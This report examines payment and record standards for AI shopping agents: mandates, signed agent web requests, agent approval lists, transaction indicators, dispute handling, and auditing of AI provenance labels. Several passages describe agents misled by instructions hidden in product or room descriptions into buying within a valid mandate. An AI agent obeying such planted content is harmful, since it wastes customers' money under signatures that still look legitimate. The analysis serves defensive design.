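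Refunds are another case. If the customer returns $20 of food from the second basket, the total falls to $230, and the $60 basket would bring it to $290, which is within the budget. But AP2's budget rule adds up approved payments and doesn't provide for subtracting refunds, so a bank that followed it literally would still refuse the $60 basket. EMVCo includes activities after a transaction among the situations that may need a shared record.

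Visa already offers something similar for its own service. According to the *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a Visa company, a business's agent can register a purchase intent, update or cancel it, and request payment credentials for it. EMVCo's version could cover cards from several networks, which the customer with two cards needs.

A shared total also has to stay correct when two purchases arrive together. With $50 left, the agent might order $40 of food from shop A and $30 from shop B at once. If both banks read the balance before either payment goes through, each will see enough money for its own payment, and the total will reach $320, which is $20 over the limit. Dakota, a payments platform that offers budgets of this kind, warns developers that reading the remaining budget does not reserve any of it, and makes the binding check when the payment arrives.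 EMVCo's service would need a similar check, or a way to reserve the money first.

The participants would also have to agree on what happens when the service is unavailable. Dakota refuses a payment if it cannot calculate the remaining budget. This protects the budget, but a brief outage of a global service could stop agents from buying food, medicine or train tickets for millions of people. For small amounts, it might be better to approve the payment and correct the total later.

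### What the register would know about people

A register of mandates would hold a new kind of personal data. Banks already know where their customers have spent money. The register would also record what customers plan to buy, including things they never buy, and the most they are willing to pay.

The customer's maximum price is especially sensitive. In one of AP2's examples, a customer wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. A seller that knew this limit could offer them for $990. AP2 reduces the risk by keeping payment limits out of the mandate that the shop receives, but a shared register could undo that protection if it gave shops too much access.

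EMVCo responds that only authorised parties could retrieve the data. Storing less data would be a stronger safeguard. The service could hold only the mandate's status, the amount left and a hash of the mandate, and confirm only whether a given payment, such as $60, is allowed. A shop could still discover the limit by trying one amount after another, so the service should require the agent's signature on each request.

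EMVCo wants the service to help participants interpret a customer's intent consistently, but it couldn't do so if it stored so little, because participants can't interpret instructions they are not allowed to read. The minimal version seems good enough for cumulative budgets, because the bank needs only a yes or no. Resolving a dispute over whether the agent bought the right product requires more detail, but the parties could get that from the signed mandates without keeping a central copy.

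### Instructions that do not fit into limits

People rarely give instructions as amounts and product codes. The concert customer also asks for seats close to the main stage. A bank can check the $1,000, but AP2 defines no field the bank could use to judge whether row 20 is close.

Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* gives the example of a customer who wants more dog food whenever supplies run low, for up to $80 a month. The $80 is easy to write as a budget, but the bank cannot see whether the customer is running low on dog food. More generally, the limits in Verifiable Intent cannot tie a purchase to real-world conditions at the time the agent buys, according to Borthwick, who has drafted an extension to it.

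Under AP2, the agent has to state its understanding of the task for the customer to approve. This should catch large mistakes, such as tickets for the wrong city. It would have helped the pension fund in the earlier example, whose agent misread "by Friday" as that afternoon. But customers tend to approve such screens quickly, and the agent that misunderstood the request also drafts the mandate. Shops can also insist that the customer return and confirm an order when the request is too vague.

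The first version of AP2 included a plain-language statement of the agent's understanding of the customer's request in the mandate, called "prompt playback". The current mandates have no defined field for it. Software could not have enforced this statement, but the statement would have been useful in a dispute. For example, if a customer had approved "close to the main stage" and received seats at the back, the mandate would have recorded the mismatch. The FIDO Alliance could restore the statement as an optional field, hidden from everyone except an investigator.

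### A misled agent with a valid mandate

Someone can also mislead an agent into buying a poor product at a high price from an approved shop. If the price is within the limit, the signatures and hashes will be correct, and the payment will go through.

Google designed AP2 assuming that developers cannot reliably prevent agents from being misled. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and uses the mandate to limit the damage. A misled grocery agent could waste up to $300 in November at three shops. With card details and no mandate, it could spend up to the card's limit at any shop that accepted the card.

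The protection a mandate gives depends on how tightly the customer limits it. A mandate for "anything useful" up to $5,000 leaves far more room for harm than one for a single pair of shoes from one shop, and AP2 does not require a budget at all. But tighter limits mean more approvals, which people use agents partly to avoid. For the groceries, a reasonable compromise would be to add a limit of $100 per basket and have the customer confirm anything larger.

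A valid mandate could weaken the customer's position after a bad purchase, because it would show that the customer had authorised the purchase. Banks and card networks should treat the mandate as proof of the limits the customer set, not as proof that the customer wanted the particular item.

The same threat affects who should keep the running total of spending. AP2 relies partly on the agent's own software to avoid using a mandate twice, though it requires that part of the software to be separate from the language model. Payment companies are allowed but not required to reject overlapping purchases. A total kept by a bank or a shared service is safer, because a misled agent cannot change it.

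## Identifying the agent and marking the payment

A mandate shows what a customer allowed an agent to buy, but a shop has to decide earlier whether to let the agent onto its website. Shops have good reason to block most automated visitors, since some copy prices or test stolen card numbers, but they often block legitimate ones too. For *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent two programs that identified themselves as automated to 555 merchant sites. At 105 sites (18.9%), neither program could read the home page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

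An honest agent gains little by giving its name, because anyone can copy it. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains that shops used to sort visitors by internet address and by "user agent", a line of text that names the visiting program, and that a bot can fake both. Lohe and Allen work at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites and developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Visa. The protocol adds a digital signature that is much harder to fake. Shops can already use the protocol, though at launch Visa limited the first version to its own network.

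### How an agent signs a web request

The agent's developer registers with Visa and keeps a private key. The matching public key goes into a directory that Visa hosts. The agent then signs its requests under RFC 9421, an internet standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. If an agent looks at a room on a hotel's website, the request might look like this, simplified from Lohe and Allen's sample:

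```
GET /rooms/garden-view
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Input:
  sig2=("@authority" "@path");     // signed parts: site address and page
  created=1794571200;              // time of signing
  expires=1794574800;              // one hour later
  keyid="agent-key-17";            // which public key to use
  nonce="e8N7S2MF";                // a value the agent uses only once
  tag="agent-browser-auth"         // the agent is browsing, not paying
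Signature: sig2=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The hotel can check the request itself or leave that to a company such as Cloudflare, which takes seven steps:

1. Confirm that the request has both signature headers.
2. Find the public key, either in a stored copy or in the directory.
3. Check that the current time falls between the two timestamps.
4. Check that no recent request used the same nonce.
5. Check the tag, which must be "agent-browser-auth" for browsing or "agent-payer-auth" for paying.
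6. Rebuild the text that the agent signed, using the request that arrived.
7. Verify the signature against that text with the public key.

If a thief copies the request and sends it to another shop, the rebuilt text contains a different address and the signature check fails. If the thief sends it to the same hotel again, the repeated nonce shows that it is a copy. The hotel only has to store each nonce for an hour, because the request expires after that.

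Developers have to read the details closely. Lohe and Allen's own sample has the general tag "web-bot-auth", which would fail the fifth check.

The signature protects only the parts of the request that the agent lists. In the sample, the agent lists the site address and the page, but not the details that can follow a question mark in a web address. Agents may use those details to send the customer's email address, loyalty number or a reference to a stored card, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025). The protocol therefore has further signatures for recognising the customer and for payment, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. A hotel that checked only the first signature could accept a genuine agent's request with someone else's loyalty number in it.

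Visa built its protocol on Web Bot Auth, a proposal for signing automated web traffic. Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses it, and American Express plans to, so a shop can run much the same check for all three networks. But Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* puts signature checks at the second of three levels of preparation, so a shop at the first level may sell to agents without verifying who runs them.

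### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a registered key recently made this request for this page, and that the hotel has not already accepted it. The tag adds the agent's declared purpose.

Visa goes further and describes the signature as proof that the agent has the user's permission to act. That claim is too strong for the basic signature, which is made with the agent's key rather than the customer's. The hotel has to trust that the operator, the company that runs the agent, obtained the customer's permission. A passkey or a mandate signed on the customer's device is better evidence. In the Agentic Ready programme, Visa identified the agent and also secured every completed payment with the cardholder's passkey.

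A signature, like a mandate, remains valid even if someone has misled the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a room description. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites experiments on shopping agents with AP2-style mandates, where the signed records did not protect the agents' reasoning from malicious product content.

This makes one of Cloudflare's plans risky. Lohe and Allen describe a setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass a shop's other bot protection and its firewall rules. The setting would save shops work, but it would also let through registered agents that had been misled. A cautious hotel would admit registered agents but still limit how many rooms each could book in an hour.

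### Who approves an agent

"Know your agent" checks are named after the "know your customer" checks that banks run on new account holders. Each card network approves agents for its own directory. In June, Visa (2026) announced an Agentic Directory of agents and merchants it has verified as legitimate, but did not explain what it checks or how it removes an agent.

On 10 September, Visa began work on a shared approach with Mastercard and Ant International, which runs the Alipay+ network of digital wallets. According to Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), the companies want to link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, assess it against shared requirements for security and behaviour, and monitor its transactions continuously. They have not published the requirements and have agreed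 only to "explore" common principles.

Jiang-Ming Yang, Ant International's chief innovation officer, told CNBC that the goal is for an agent registered with Ant not to have to register again with Visa and Mastercard, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. But each network will still verify agents and make its own decisions, so Visa could refuse an agent that Ant had accepted. In the near term, the companies are more likely to share evidence, such as proof of who operates an agent, than to accept each other's approvals. They are working through a platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, so the first results will probably apply in Singapore.

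An agent's behaviour is harder to certify than its identity because a test result goes out of date when the operator changes the agent, as with FIX's certificates for trading algorithms. Monitoring could catch some of these changes. If customers used to dispute one in 1,000 of an agent's purchases and now dispute one in 50, the network has reason to investigate, even if the operator reported no change.

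A shop can stop an agent by blocking it, a customer by cancelling its mandate, and the network by withdrawing its approval. The network could presumably do this by removing the operator's public key from its directory. The removal might not take effect everywhere at once, because Cloudflare checks the directory only if it has no stored copy of the key. Until Cloudflare refreshes that copy, it could keep accepting a key that Visa has removed.

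Removing a key could also affect too many people. If an operator uses one key for all its customers, removing it would stop every purchase those customers have in progress. Operators could reduce the damage by using a separate key for each version of an agent, so the network could stop only the faulty version.

### Telling the bank that an agent took part

The web signature reaches only the hotel or its traffic filter. To collect the money, the hotel sends a separate card message to the customer's bank. The bank learns about the agent only if that message, or the payment token in it, has a place for the information.

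Without it, the bank may mistake a legitimate agent for a thief. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by a US law firm, explains how this happens during a 3-D Secure check. The bank's software examines up to 150 pieces of data, including the customer's device and typing rhythm. An agent often runs in a data centre and does not type, so the software asks for a one-time code by text message. The agent can't receive the code, so the payment fails.

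A transaction indicator is a code that marks a payment as made by an agent. A bank that received one could send a passkey request to the customer's phone instead of a text message to the agent. The indicator would also help classify the payment. Card rules distinguish payments started by the cardholder from those started by a merchant under earlier permission. An agent's purchase fits neither type well, because the customer may be asleep and may never have dealt with the merchant. FBT Gibbons found no dedicated category for such purchases in the card networks' rules as of April 2026.

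An indicator from EMVCo is still only a possibility, so any current requirement has to come from the networks, and Visa has gone furthest. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) date Visa's agentic framework to 18 April in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's rules now require identity verification and a token provisioned for the purpose in agentic transactions. The token works as a marker if the bank can tell that it belongs to an agent. In June, Visa said it was also adding token data about the type of transaction and who is making the payment.

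Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents in April. Its Agent Pay programme gives agents a token that fits into a shop's existing card form, so the shop does not have to change its website.

The card networks' updates for October and November 2026 come closer to an indicator for agents. *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), the card processor Marqeta's list of the changes, includes new Mastercard codes for programmes behind digital purchases. It also includes a requirement that issuers receive data meant to show more clearly all third parties in token payments. Either change could help a bank recognise an agent, but none of the list's summaries mentions AI agents.

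Another Visa change on the same list, to the marker for payments that start with a QR code, is a good model for an agent indicator. Visa is making that marker available both when the bank approves a payment and when the payment clears. An agent indicator should also be available at both stages, because customers often notice a wrong purchase only after it has cleared.

| Body | What identifies or marks the agent | Status in December 2026 |
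|---|---|---|
| Visa | Identity verification and a provisioned token | Required by Visa's rules, according to FBT Gibbons |
| Visa | More token data about who is paying | Announced in June 2026 |
| Mastercard | Agent Pay registration and token | Available as a product; no mention of agents in the public rules as of April 2026 |
| Mastercard | New codes for digital purchases and more data on third parties | Scheduled for October and November 2026; no mention of AI agents in Marqeta's summaries |
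| American Express | Web Bot Auth signatures | Planned |
| EMVCo | A common agent indicator | Possible later work |

### Payments outside the card networks

An agent can also pay by bank transfer, which uses other standards. ISO 20022 is an international message format that banks use for many transfers, including cross-border payments over the Swift network. Nacha sets the rules for ACH transfers between US bank accounts.

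Some long-standing fields in payment standards could give a bank partial information about a payment made by an agent. ISO 20022 has a field for an initiating party other than the account holder, which could name the agent's operator. Nacha's WEB code marks debits that a consumer authorises online. Neither would show that an AI system chose the payee or the amount. It is unclear whether a dedicated field for agents is being prepared for ISO 20022, Swift or Nacha.

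The payment method can matter more to the customer than any marker. FBT Gibbons points to x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. These payments settle at once, and the customer has no standard right to reverse them. Even a complete record of the agent's mistake would then be of little use at the bank, which has no card payment to reverse.

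### A disputed hotel booking

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room for three nights, for no more than $900. The agent books a non-refundable room for $840. The customer's plans change, the hotel refuses a refund, and the customer tells the bank they never approved the purchase.

Suppose also that every useful record exists, an optimistic assumption in December 2026. The mandate contains the hotel's name and the $900 limit but not the refund condition.

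| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What the bank can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and agent indicator | The bank | An agent paid with its own token | To handle the claim as a dispute about an agent, not a stolen card |
| Web signature and directory entry | The hotel and Visa | A registered agent made the request, and who operates it | That the buyer was not an unknown bot, and whom to ask for the log |
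| Mandate | The company that supplied the token | The hotel and the $900 limit | That the payment was within the signed limits |
| Signed checkout | The hotel | The room, the price and perhaps the refund terms | Whether the hotel charged what it offered |
| Agent's log | The operator | The request for a refundable room | That the agent made a mistake, if the log is accurate |

The bank can use the first three records to reject the fraud claim. The customer's request for a refundable room would help their case most, but it appears only in the log, which is controlled by the operator, the company at fault.

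A customer who can prove the agent made a mistake may still not get a refund from the bank. In the US, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic payments, meaning payments made by someone without actual authority. FBT Gibbons argues that a customer who gave an agent access has probably authorised its purchases in this sense, even if it bought the wrong type of replacement filter at double the price. Credit cards come under a different rule, and regulators have not settled how either rule applies to agents. The hotel sold what it offered, so the customer's fairest claim is against the agent's operator, who is identified in the directory entry.

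Now suppose a thief used the customer's stolen password to set up the agent. The web signature, the directory entry and the indicator would all look the same, because a genuine agent made the booking. The bank should therefore first check how someone approved the agent, since that evidence would differ. The claim of theft is weak if a passkey on the customer's phone signed the mandate, but plausible if the operator signed on the customer's behalf after a password login.

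The hotel may also be at fault. Its page might have advertised free cancellation while the signed checkout omitted the terms, so the only record of the page would be the agent's own. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that unclear terms are common. They examined four large merchants in detail, and each left either the total price or a refund term undetermined. In a wider assessment of 330 online stores, they could determine the full price at only 18. A hotel could prevent much of this by putting the full price and the cancellation terms in the checkout document it signs.

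### Who gets left off the list

There is a strong case for approval lists. A small hotel can't investigate thousands of agents, so without a list it will probably block them all or admit them all unchecked. Many sites already turn away automated visitors that identify themselves, so a list could let in more agents than get in today. It also gives the hotel and the bank a company to contact when something goes wrong.

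Approval is hardest for small developers to afford. If certification cost $50,000, an operator with a million customers would pay five cents per customer, and one with 1,000 customers would pay $50. Separate checks by Visa, Mastercard and Ant would multiply the cost, which is a good argument for their joint work. People who run an open-source agent on their own computer may have no company to register. The joint plan could still include them, because it would allow an agent to be linked to a cardholder instead of an operator.

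The networks also have a commercial interest in whom they approve. Visa announced a partnership with OpenAI on the same day as its directory. This is a reason to publish the criteria for approval, though it does not show favouritism. FBT Gibbons expects control of payment infrastructure to raise questions under competition law.

Card networks' lists could also determine which agents may read a shop's pages. A price-comparison agent never pays, yet under Cloudflare's planned setting it might need to register with Visa or Mastercard to avoid being blocked by the shop. Shops can prevent this by treating the browsing and payment tags differently. They could let any agent with a verifiable signature browse, within reasonable limits, and require a network's approval only for payment.

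Strict lists may also make agents harder to detect. An agent that cannot get approval can work inside the customer's own browser and look like an ordinary visitor. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that in August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its users' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to announce the agent. So shops can't count on the courts to make agents identify themselves, and they will get more honest signatures if small developers have a realistic way onto the list. Neither Visa's June announcement nor the joint one in September offers a rejected developer a way to appeal.

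## Getting firms to fill in the fields truthfully

A standards body can define a field for AI agents, but many firms will leave an optional field empty if filling it in costs them money and mainly helps someone else. Earlier fields and technologies spread once someone with power over the firms made it expensive not to adopt them. Asset managers put this pressure on brokers from 2011, US card networks on shops from 2015, and the EU on investment firms in 2018.

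### Asset managers and their brokers

A broker that buys shares for a fund reports each trade back to it. In that report, tags 29, 30 and 851 cover the broker's capacity, the market and the effect on liquidity. They help the fund judge whether the broker chose a market for the fund's benefit or the broker's own. Brokers used to report markets inconsistently. In February 2011, groups of asset managers within FIX published guidelines that called for all three tags on every trade. According to the *Best Practices Announcement*, brokers were to give the official code of each market and avoid vague entries such as "Other" and "Not Specified".

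The guidelines were voluntary. One of the group's co-chairs said on FIX's forum that once a broker had built the feature, a client only had to ask for it. Clients did ask, and Finance Magnates reported that many brokers adopted the guidelines as a result. A head of dealing at an investment manager later told Global Trading that the tags caught on only because asset managers insisted on "no tags, no flow", meaning that brokers who left out the tags would get no orders. This is one participant's recollection, and there seem to be no public figures on how many orders brokers lost. But the threat was credible, because a fund can usually send the same order to another broker.

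By April 2015, funds in the US were getting market information back on a little over 90% of trades, and on 70% to 80% globally, according to a panellist quoted in *Buy Side Seeks Execution Transparency* (Flanagan, 2015). New FIX connections came with the three tags already set up, but information on liquidity lagged behind.

One reason may be that the right value for tag 851 is not always clear. A developer asked on the forum what to enter when a dark pool, a venue that hides orders until they trade, matches two orders at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, since neither side has obviously added or removed liquidity. The co-chair suggested leaving the tag out or entering "added", and admitted that the group had no clear answer. A fund that insisted on a value might have received a meaningless one. FIX's proposed field for machine-led decisions could have the same problem if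 asset managers demand it before FIX has defined it properly.

Asset managers could put the same pressure on brokers that use AI agents, but FIX has only proposed the fields they would ask for. A broker has much less power over a fund, because the broker might have to turn away a paying client to find out whether the fund's agent chose an order.

Hospitals pay their software suppliers, so they could already require HL7's draft AI label in purchase contracts. But a hospital can hardly refuse a patient's laboratory result because the clinic that sent it does not use the label.

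### Card networks and the cost of fraud

Suppose a thief copies the magnetic stripe of a bank card onto a blank card and uses it to buy a $500 television. In the US, the bank that issued the original card generally bore the loss until 1 October 2015. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that from that date, the shop paid the $500 if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could not read chips. If both had chip technology, or neither did, the bank generally still paid.

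The card networks announced the change in 2011 and 2012. No US law required it, but the networks could impose it because banks and shops have to accept a network's rules to issue or take its cards.

Hayashi and colleagues found that shops' fraud losses on in-person signature payments, as a share of sales, rose sixfold between the year starting in October 2013 and the year starting in October 2015. For every $100,000 in sales, shops lost more than $90 on magnetic-stripe payments and about 20 cents on chip payments. Overall fraud on magnetic-stripe payments had not risen, so they attribute the increase in shops' losses mainly to the new rule.

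The change also hurt some shops that had tried to comply. A new terminal couldn't process chip payments until it was certified, and many small and mid-sized shops had to wait. While they waited, they paid for counterfeit fraud as if they had done nothing. In 2016 Visa gave shops some relief, for example by not charging them for counterfeit purchases under $25. The networks also gave fuel stations more time, first moving their deadline from October 2017 to October 2020, because the conversion cost more and took longer for them, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*.

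According to Visa (2019), the number of US storefronts that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, about 80% of the total. By March 2019, losses from counterfeit cards had fallen by 87% at shops that had completed the upgrade and by 62% across all shops.

However, thieves shifted to online purchases, where chips offer no protection and a card number is often enough. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve study (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), estimates that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, for a total increase of about $400 million. A strict rule for agents that pay by card could likewise push less scrupulous operators towards other ways to pay.

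The card networks have the same power over agent payments. They could make whoever omits an agent indicator pay for a disputed purchase. As of December 2026, none appears to have announced such a rule, and EMVCo has not yet defined a common indicator.

Copying the chip rule directly would also be unfair to shops. A bank can tell whether a chip was used in a payment, because only the chip can produce the right code. But a shop may not know that a visitor using an ordinary browser is an agent. The agent's operator does know, so it should bear the loss if it hides this. A network could make operators accept this rule when they register, though it wouldn't cover operators that never register.

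### The EU and the legal entity identifier

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. From 3 January 2018, MiFIR, the EU regulation that accompanies MiFID II, required investment firms to identify corporate clients by LEI in trade reports. Firms could not provide a reportable service to a client without an LEI, wherever the client was based, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *LEI Requirements under MiFID II Delayed*. People in the industry called this rule "No LEI, No Trade".

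Companies rushed to get LEIs. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the system, counted almost 400,000 new LEIs in the last quarter of 2017 and 167,353 in the first quarter of 2018. At the end of March 2018, roughly half of the 1.1 million LEIs were less than six months old. In January 2018 alone, companies obtained 95,820 codes, 17 times as many as a year earlier, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2018).

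Even so, many companies were not ready. Two weeks before the deadline, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) relaxed the rule for six months. A firm could serve a client without an LEI if it first collected the documents to apply for one on the client's behalf. A trading venue could report its own LEI when a non-EU issuer, the company behind a traded security, had none. Some entries from those months therefore identify the venue instead of the issuer, and anyone who uses the data has to allow for that.

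The FCA had to change a validation rule in its reporting system to allow the relief, which means software was already checking the field. With the immediate threat to trading removed, companies kept applying for codes, but more slowly, according to A-Team Insight. The relief ended on 2 July 2018, and national regulators moved from monitoring to supervisory action, as ESMA had announced in *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018).

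| Case | Who had the power | What holding out cost | Uptake | Equivalent for AI agents in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags 29, 30 and 851 | Asset managers | Orders from clients | Market data on just over 90% of US trades after four years | Clients could demand the fields from brokers, but FIX has only proposed them |
| Chip terminals | Card networks | Counterfeit fraud losses | About 80% of US storefronts in under four years | Networks could reassign losses, but EMVCo has no common agent indicator |
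| LEI | EU lawmakers and regulators | The right to trade for the client | About half of all codes issued in six months | EU rules already require an entry for the responsible algorithm, but do not distinguish AI agents |

The LEI spread fastest, but this does not prove that law works better than the other methods, because the LEI was also easier to adopt. A company can get one by applying, whereas shops had to buy new terminals and have them certified.

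The LEI was also easier to enforce than an AI label would be. Every corporate client needs a code, so software can reject a report with an empty field, and anyone can look a code up in a public register. Software could not reject a record just because its AI label was empty, since many records involve no AI, and there is no common register of agents.

Standards bodies could solve part of this by requiring a yes or no in every record. Software could then flag an empty field as an error, and a firm that wanted to hide its use of AI would have to enter a false "no". HL7's draft label can only be present or absent, so a clinic that forgets it sends the same data as one that used no AI.

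### Fines for a wrong Y or N

Tag 1028 already requires firms to state whether a person or a system entered a futures order, and CME has fined firms for getting it wrong. UBS Securities paid $2,500 for sending messages with the wrong value in the first quarter of 2018, according to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2018). According to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2023), Interactive Brokers paid $10,000 for wrong values in the first quarter of 2023, incorrect operator IDs, and failing to show that it could monitor an automated trading system whenever it was running. DV Trading paid $2,000 for failing to correctly identify the person who entered manual messages, according to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2021).

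CME's fines for reporting errors are small. Under its fast procedure for handling these errors, it can fine a firm between $1,000 and $10,000 per offence and may send a warning letter first, according to CME Group's *Summary Fines for Reporting Infractions* (2020). It gives no more than one warning for the same offence in 12 months and can refer egregious cases for formal charges. The median fine in CME's disciplinary notices from 2018 to 2024 was $40,000, according to Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices*. The most common offence in those notices was spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they are filled.

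CME also reports each fine to the US futures regulator and enters it in an industry database. The fine and the report are probably enough to make a firm fix a careless mistake, but a firm with a strong reason to lie could treat $10,000 as a business expense. More firms may be tempted to lie in fields for AI than in tag 1028. A software supplier might lose customers if doctors distrust results with an AI label, while a trading firm gains little by labelling an automated order as manual.

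The notices do not explain how CME found the errors. All three cases cover exactly one calendar quarter, which suggests routine reviews. Some errors can be detected from the messages alone. CME lets a team that runs an automated system share an operator ID, but only for automated orders, so a message with a team's ID and a Y for "manual" must be wrong. An exchange could also question 40 "manual" orders that arrive in one second under one person's name.

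For other errors, an exchange needs the firm's own records. CME and ICE Futures U.S. both require firms to keep the tag's value in the logs of the system where the order began. If the log has N and the exchange received Y, something changed the value on the way. But if the same faulty setting produced both values, they will match and both will be wrong. ICE has also fined a firm for failing to keep required order data, according to FX News Group's *ICE fines Marex North America*. Without such penalties, a firm could avoid a fine for false entries by losing its logs.

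Exchanges hold the firm responsible even if a machine or a supplier made the mistake. Under ICE Futures U.S. (2026) rules, a firm is responsible for tag 1028 even when a third party fills it in. In *Settlement of Charges Against Marex Financial* (2024), the exchange also cites its duty-to-supervise rule, which treats the activity of automated trading systems like that of employees. Marex agreed to pay $25,000 over shared trader IDs and misreported trades, without admitting or denying the violations. The case did not involve AI, but under the same rule a firm could not excuse a false entry by blaming its AI agent.

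### Comparing two accounts of the same trade

Regulators that receive billions of reports need software to find errors. In 2025, about 6,800 firms reported 9.2 billion transactions under MiFIR, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026). ESMA found consistency problems in the data, mainly in timestamps, quantities and transaction identification codes.

ESMA has a stronger check for derivatives because both parties to a contract report it. If one reports a contract worth €5 million and the other reports €50 million, at least one is wrong. ESMA also looks for reports with no matching report from the other party, and their number has fallen significantly.

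A similar comparison would work for agent payments. If an operator's records show 1,000 purchases at a shop and the banks received only 900 agent indicators for them, 100 indicators are missing. The comparison fails if both sides copy the same wrong value, or if only one side knows the answer. For example, a hospital usually cannot tell whether a clinic used AI, so it has nothing to compare with the clinic's label.

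Regulators also have to decide how many errors to tolerate. In December 2024, 1.36% of the relevant derivatives records named the wrong entity as responsible for reporting, according to S&P Global (2025). This was below ESMA's general threshold of 5%, but ESMA published the figure because it considered the field crucial. A threshold of 5% of all records would be too lenient for an AI label. If AI influenced 3,000 of a clinic's 10,000 records and the clinic failed to label 300 of them, its error rate would be 3%, within the threshold, even though it had missed one in ten of the records that needed a label.

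### An audit of 10,000 records

Suppose an auditor wants to check that clinic's labels. The clinic has put the label on 90% of the records that AI influenced and on no others:

| | AI involved | No AI involved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 2,700 | 0 | 2,700 |
| Not labelled | 300 | 7,000 | 7,300 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

The auditor can see only the totals on the right. Checking the 2,700 labelled records would reveal incorrect labels but not missing ones. To find those, the auditor has to randomly sample the 7,300 unlabelled records, of which 300, or about 4.1%, involve AI.

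Each record the auditor draws has a chance of about 7,000 in 7,300 of being correctly unlabelled. The chance that a sample of 72 contains at least one missing label is therefore:

```
1 − (7,000 / 7,300)^72 ≈ 0.95
```

On average, the sample will contain about three missing labels. At ten minutes a record, the check takes 12 hours.

A sample of 72 records is large enough to detect a problem of this size, but too small to measure it precisely. If the auditor finds three missing labels, the true rate among the unlabelled records could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%, so the clinic might have labelled anywhere from 76% to 98% of its AI-influenced records. If the auditor checked 1,000 records and found 41 missing labels, that last range would narrow to roughly 87% to 93%, but the work would take about 167 hours.

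An auditor who finds no missing labels in a sample of 72 records could also wrongly conclude that none are missing, when as many as 300 of the clinic's other records could lack one. If the clinic had labelled 99% of its AI-influenced records, the auditor would need to sample nearly 700 records for the same 95% chance of finding a missing label.

This assumes that the auditor can recognise AI's involvement. A potassium value of 4.1 looks the same whether a nurse typed it or an agent extracted it from a PDF, so the auditor needs an independent source, such as the AI supplier's bill, the log of the server that runs the model, or a record of the agent's calls to other software. If the supplier charged for 3,000 documents and the clinic labelled 2,700 as AI-processed, the auditor has reason to look further even before drawing a sample.

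If the log identifies every record the AI system worked on, software can compare the whole log with the labels, so the auditor doesn't need a sample. Sampling is useful when someone has to trace each record by hand through several systems.

The log must also be independent of the label, because if one program writes both, a single fault can remove both. A doctor who pastes in text from a private chatbot account leaves no trace in either. The auditor could ask staff which tools they use, or check the clinic's network records for visits to AI services, but will still miss some cases.

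### Common signs of bad data

Auditors can spot several problems before they open any logs, such as a field with the same value in every record. If a fund's orders all show "low urgency", even on days when it had to sell quickly, the software is probably inserting a default value.

Some defaults can become wrong when the way people work changes. ICE automatically enters Y for orders from its web and mobile trading screens because a person normally uses them. If an AI agent took control of a trader's browser and clicked the buttons, the order would still be marked Y. A standards body should therefore ask which existing defaults are correct only when a person is operating the software.

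It is harder to punish a clinic for labelling every record, because each label looks cautious. If the clinic put the label on all 10,000 records, it would never miss an AI-influenced one, but 7,000 of its labels would be wrong. A doctor who saw the label on every result would soon ignore it. Clinics have a reason to label every record if auditors penalise only missing labels, so auditors should also sample the labelled records and count those in which AI played no part.

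A field can also disappear between systems. A clinic may send 2,700 labelled records to a regional server that copies the results but drops the labels. An auditor who checked only the clinic would find nothing wrong. Comparing the number of labels at each stage would show where they were lost.

Sometimes a field contains a value from the wrong source. According to Flanagan, the asset managers who asked for better trade reports found that some timestamps came from the trading venue, as they wanted, but others came from an intermediate gateway. An AI record could go wrong in the same way if a hospital's import software replaced the time the model ran with the time the record arrived.

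The last common sign is a provenance record that names a product but not its version, which HL7's draft allows. The asset managers addressed a similar problem in 2011 by ruling out vague market names. HL7 could similarly require either a version or an explicit statement that the clinic does not know it. Auditors could then start with the clinics that answer "unknown" most often.

### What signatures and tests can prove

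A digital signature protects a record from later changes, but it cannot show that the record was true to begin with. If a clinic's software lists a nurse as the reviewer of every result, even those no nurse reviewed, the clinic can put valid signatures on 10,000 false entries.

A signature still helps with enforcement, but only if it covers the AI label. If the clinic signs a record without the label and an auditor later finds the result in the model's log, the clinic cannot easily claim that the hospital removed the label.

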